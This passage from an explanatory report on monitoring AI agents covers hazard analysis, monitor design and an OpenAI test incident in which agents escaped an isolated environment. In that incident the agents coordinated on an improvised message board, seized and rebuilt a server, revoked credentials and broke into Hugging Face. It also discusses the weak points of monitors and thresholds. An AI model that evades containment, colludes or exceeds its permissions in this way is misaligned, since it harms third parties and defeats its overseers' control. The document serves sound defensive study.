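An STPA-style hazard analysis of the sales agent might start with the loss "outsiders obtain customer data". Sending data to an outside destination is unsafe when the data include customer records and the company has not approved the destination for them. The agent might do this because it misread its instructions, followed text that an attacker had planted on a web page, or looked for another way to deliver the report after the usual one failed. As with the insulin pump, a check on the final command works whatever the cause.

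Five signals bear on this action:

| Signal | What it shows | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | The commands the agent gave, in order | What a program does after the agent starts it |
| Permissions used | Which account or key opened which file | Whether the task required it, and which agent acted if several share a key |
| Network destinations | Where data went, and how much | The content, if encrypted, and whether the recipient passed it on |
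| Changes to outside systems | The actual effect, such as a new public post | Data that the agent only read, and changes that the system's owner does not report |
| Stated reasoning | What the agent is trying to achieve, often before it acts | Anything that influenced the action but that the model did not write down |

No signal in the table reveals the unsafe action alone. The tool calls show that the agent opened customer records, which is normal, and the network log shows a connection to an outside site, which may also be normal. A monitor has to remember the first event when it judges the second:

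If the agent has opened a customer record at any earlier step, every later destination must be on the approved list.

This is a safety property in the technical sense, so a finite log can prove that the agent violated it. Its weakness is that the restriction never expires, so an agent that opens one customer record at nine in the morning will set off an alarm if it downloads harmless software from an unlisted site at four in the afternoon. The company can reduce these false alarms by starting each task in a new session without access to the earlier material.

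The rule also misses a chart that identifies a customer by name, if the agent posts it to an approved site. Catching that takes something closer to judgement, so the full requirement combines the rule with a second model. The figures are illustrative:

The safety case depends on customer records staying inside the company. A program that the agent cannot alter logs every tool call with its time, the account used, and the destination and size of anything sent. Once the agent has opened a customer record, the program holds any transmission to a destination not on the approved list. Every ten calls, and before anything goes on the public website, a second model reads the whole sequence of calls and the agent's stated reasoning. It pauses the session if the agent seems to be working towards something the user did not ask for. If the engineer on duty does not respond within 15 minutes, the session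 ends and its keys stop working. Only the data protection officer may release held data.

The program holds the data back because nobody can undo a publication, as the GitHub case showed. The session must stay paused while the engineer decides, because an agent that makes one call every two seconds would otherwise make 450 more calls in 15 minutes.

### Watching the whole sequence

OpenAI paused internal access to the model because of the GitHub submission and other unwanted actions, and then built a monitor of this general type. Its existing controls judged each action separately, while the new monitor reads the whole sequence so far and checks for signs that the model is getting around a user's instruction or a safety limit. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work continues.

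To test the monitor, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. OpenAI gives no numbers. The test also has the same weakness as the injected faults in the braking system, because its cases came from failures the developers already knew about.

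The severity judgements are also open to some doubt. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on a shared machine, but the command timed out before it took effect. An operator who rates near misses like this one by their outcome loses the warning they provide.

Letting the user release the session is convenient because the user knows the task. But the user also wants the task finished, so they may approve a doubtful sequence of actions. Someone else should have to agree to actions that affect other people, such as publishing data.

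On 20 July 2026, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it had restored limited access. That same day, it found evidence that other OpenAI agents had broken into another company.

### Four warnings before the link to Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that customers' models have, to measure the models' full ability, and relied on an isolated environment to contain the agents. The agents still reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

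*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff of the evaluation organisation METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had intended to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

The technical report that OpenAI published in August lists several earlier warnings.

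| Date | What people or monitors noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent use a message board, and saw forbidden internet access | The report describes no response |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the internal network | Staff traced the scan to ExploitGym and found the message board, but the on-call team advised that the run need not stop |
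| 5 July | An alarm followed the failure of a server that supplied software to the agents | Staff found that agents had taken control of the server, rebuilt it and revoked their credentials; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual use of accounts | Staff stopped the tests and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice and act on warnings. For 27 June, only the failure to act applies. The tool raised an alarm and the responders identified the right test, but apparently they had no rule requiring them to stop the run if agents communicated across a boundary. On 5 and 6 July, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand what it meant.

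The on-call staff can be partly defended. ExploitGym exists to make agents attack software, so an alarm about suspicious activity there is weak evidence of a problem. A better trigger would be an agent crossing the boundary of the test, since none was supposed to reach the public internet. After the server was rebuilt, agents first reached an outside website just after midnight on 8 July, more than three days before Hugging Face's systems first disclosed internal data to them. A monitor on network destinations, with exceptions for sites that the software server needed, could have raised an alarm during those three days.

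Detection took much longer. The alarm on 19 July came more than eight days after that first disclosure. It concerned the agents' actions inside OpenAI's systems, which played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. In its account, OpenAI mentions no alarm about the attack itself. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

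Staff did not begin to stop the tests until five and a half hours after the last alarm. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys.

### Records that nobody was reading

The logs contained the evidence throughout but, like the driverless car's data recorder, had no trigger. METR received 1.2 million message board entries and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, all with the agents' stated reasoning. The agents' actions left their aim unclear, but from the reasoning METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. OpenAI describes them as searching for solutions to the test.

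The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct those times. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and some messages had passed through other channels. METR thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the message board's records but could not rule it out. An operator should therefore record the time of every action and store the log where the agent cannot reach it.

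No team of people could have read these records as they appeared. If the average transcript had two million tokens (word fragments averaging three-quarters of a word), the 1,300 transcripts would contain about two billion words, which would take one person 65 working years to read at 250 words a minute. METR used AI agents for most of the reading, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided. Those agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, so the monitor and the system it monitored may well share blind spots.

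METR's report is independent evidence about the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. It does not cover OpenAI's safeguards or response, so OpenAI is the only source for the table of warnings.

### Reading the stated reasoning everywhere

OpenAI previously monitored models' stated reasoning, or *chain of thought*, mainly when its staff used models for coding. It now aims to cover every workload where a model has access to tools, including training and tests. The monitors check the reasoning and actions together for signs of problems such as deception, data theft or attempts to get around safeguards.

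The plan contains most of what a monitoring requirement needs. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor finds something worrying, and the most serious alarms page them at any hour. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. That reverses the default of 27 June, when the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers. It has not published thresholds and is still developing the rules for rating the severity of each type of behaviour.

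According to OpenAI, its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it after using knowledge of the incident to improve its methods, and it gives no false alarm rate. The earlier warnings also showed that an alert does not by itself stop an agent.

The deadlines seem long for software that works this fast. On 11 July, working credentials for Hugging Face's systems were on the message board 26 minutes after the first disclosure. An alarm triggered by that disclosure could have met the 30-minute goal and still arrived too late. Staff can use the half-hour to investigate only if the most dangerous actions are already on hold.

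### A risk estimate that runs with the agent

Some researchers treat the choice of threshold as a statistical problem. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), a monitor receives a safety reading *s*ₜ at each step *t*, where a lower value means more danger. It raises an alarm at the first step *k* for which

*s*ₖ < *λ*.

Suppose the readings are 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.9, and *λ* is 0.5. The alarm goes off at the third step, and the higher reading at the fourth does not cancel it. The alarm can stop the model or trigger a stronger checker or a human review. The rule is deliberately simple, and the paper's focus is choosing *λ* so that the monitor's error risks stay provably within a limit.

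Long tasks make that choice difficult. If each harmless step has a 0.1 per cent chance of falling below *λ*, and the steps are independent, a harmless task of 1,000 steps has a 63 per cent chance of causing a false alarm. Reducing that to 5 per cent requires a per-step chance of about 0.005 per cent. A threshold tuned on short conversations could therefore interrupt a long-running agent frequently.

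The rule also compares each reading with the threshold separately, so a hundred steps at 0.6 never trigger it, even if together they amount to a leak. Each reading therefore has to reflect the whole sequence so far.

An operator may also want to know whether risk is rising across all its agents. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) describes a method by Zhang and colleagues that combines many labels from a model with a few from people. In a simplified example, a model reads 10,000 sessions and labels 3 per cent of them unsafe. People check a random 500 of the sessions. The model labelled 15 of these unsafe, but the reviewers find only 10, so the model's figure is one percentage point too high and the corrected estimate is 2 per cent. Zhang and colleagues also calculate a lower bound on the true risk that stays valid however often the operator checks it. If even the lower bound exceeds the permitted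 level, the rise is unlikely to be chance. The method depends on reviewers recognising unsafe sessions.

Banerjee and Raju's own model tries to estimate where the risk comes from as well. They define risk as expected harm, the sum over all outcomes of

probability × size of the harm.

For the sales agent, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a leak that costs $1 million adds $1,000 to the expected loss, while a 1 in 20 chance of a spoiled draft that costs $200 adds only $10. An operator can't observe these probabilities directly. The model therefore predicts the system's next interactions, measures how far the prediction was off, and attributes lasting deviations to the data, the hardware or the AI model. It can then change how the system uses these components.

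Banerjee and Raju support this with proofs under stated assumptions and an illustrative example, which are much weaker evidence than a trial in service. They also leave out external tools, human oversight and interactions between several AI systems, and call their version a restricted first approximation. These omissions matter a great deal for agents, because all three of the omitted factors played a part in the Hugging Face incident.

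### After the alarm

NIST held a workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026, two months before the attack. In an abstract for the workshop, Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity argued that the usual stages of incident response still apply to agents, but that each stage has a specific weak point (NIST, 2026).

ExecutiveGov's summary of NIST's workshop report lists detection first. Tools that watch networks, computers and accounts may miss planted instructions or a change in a model's behaviour, so participants also wanted records of the model's reasoning. The Hugging Face incident only partly supports their view. Conventional tools raised alarms in June and July, but the responders did not understand what the agents were doing and had no rule for when to stop them.

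An AI agent is harder to contain than an ordinary infected computer. Disconnecting one machine does not stop an agent whose keys work on ten other services, so the operator has to revoke its permissions everywhere. The operator can do that only if it knows which permissions the agent holds, which is a reason to monitor permissions before anything goes wrong. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) similarly advises organisations to monitor agents throughout a task and to have a way of halting them, though it leaves each organisation to decide the triggers.

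Investigators also struggle to reproduce what happened, because an agent may act differently the second time. OpenAI had this problem when it replayed its own model's failures. Detailed logs would help, but MeriTalk reports that participants saw a conflict between detailed logging and privacy. A complete log of the sales agent's activity, for example, would contain customer records.

Because other companies may hold part of the logs, participants called for contracts that guarantee access to evidence, audit rights and prompt notice of incidents. NIST plans to update its guidance on incident response and logging, and to write separate voluntary principles for agents that exceed their task during training and testing. Its road map sets no deadlines for this work.
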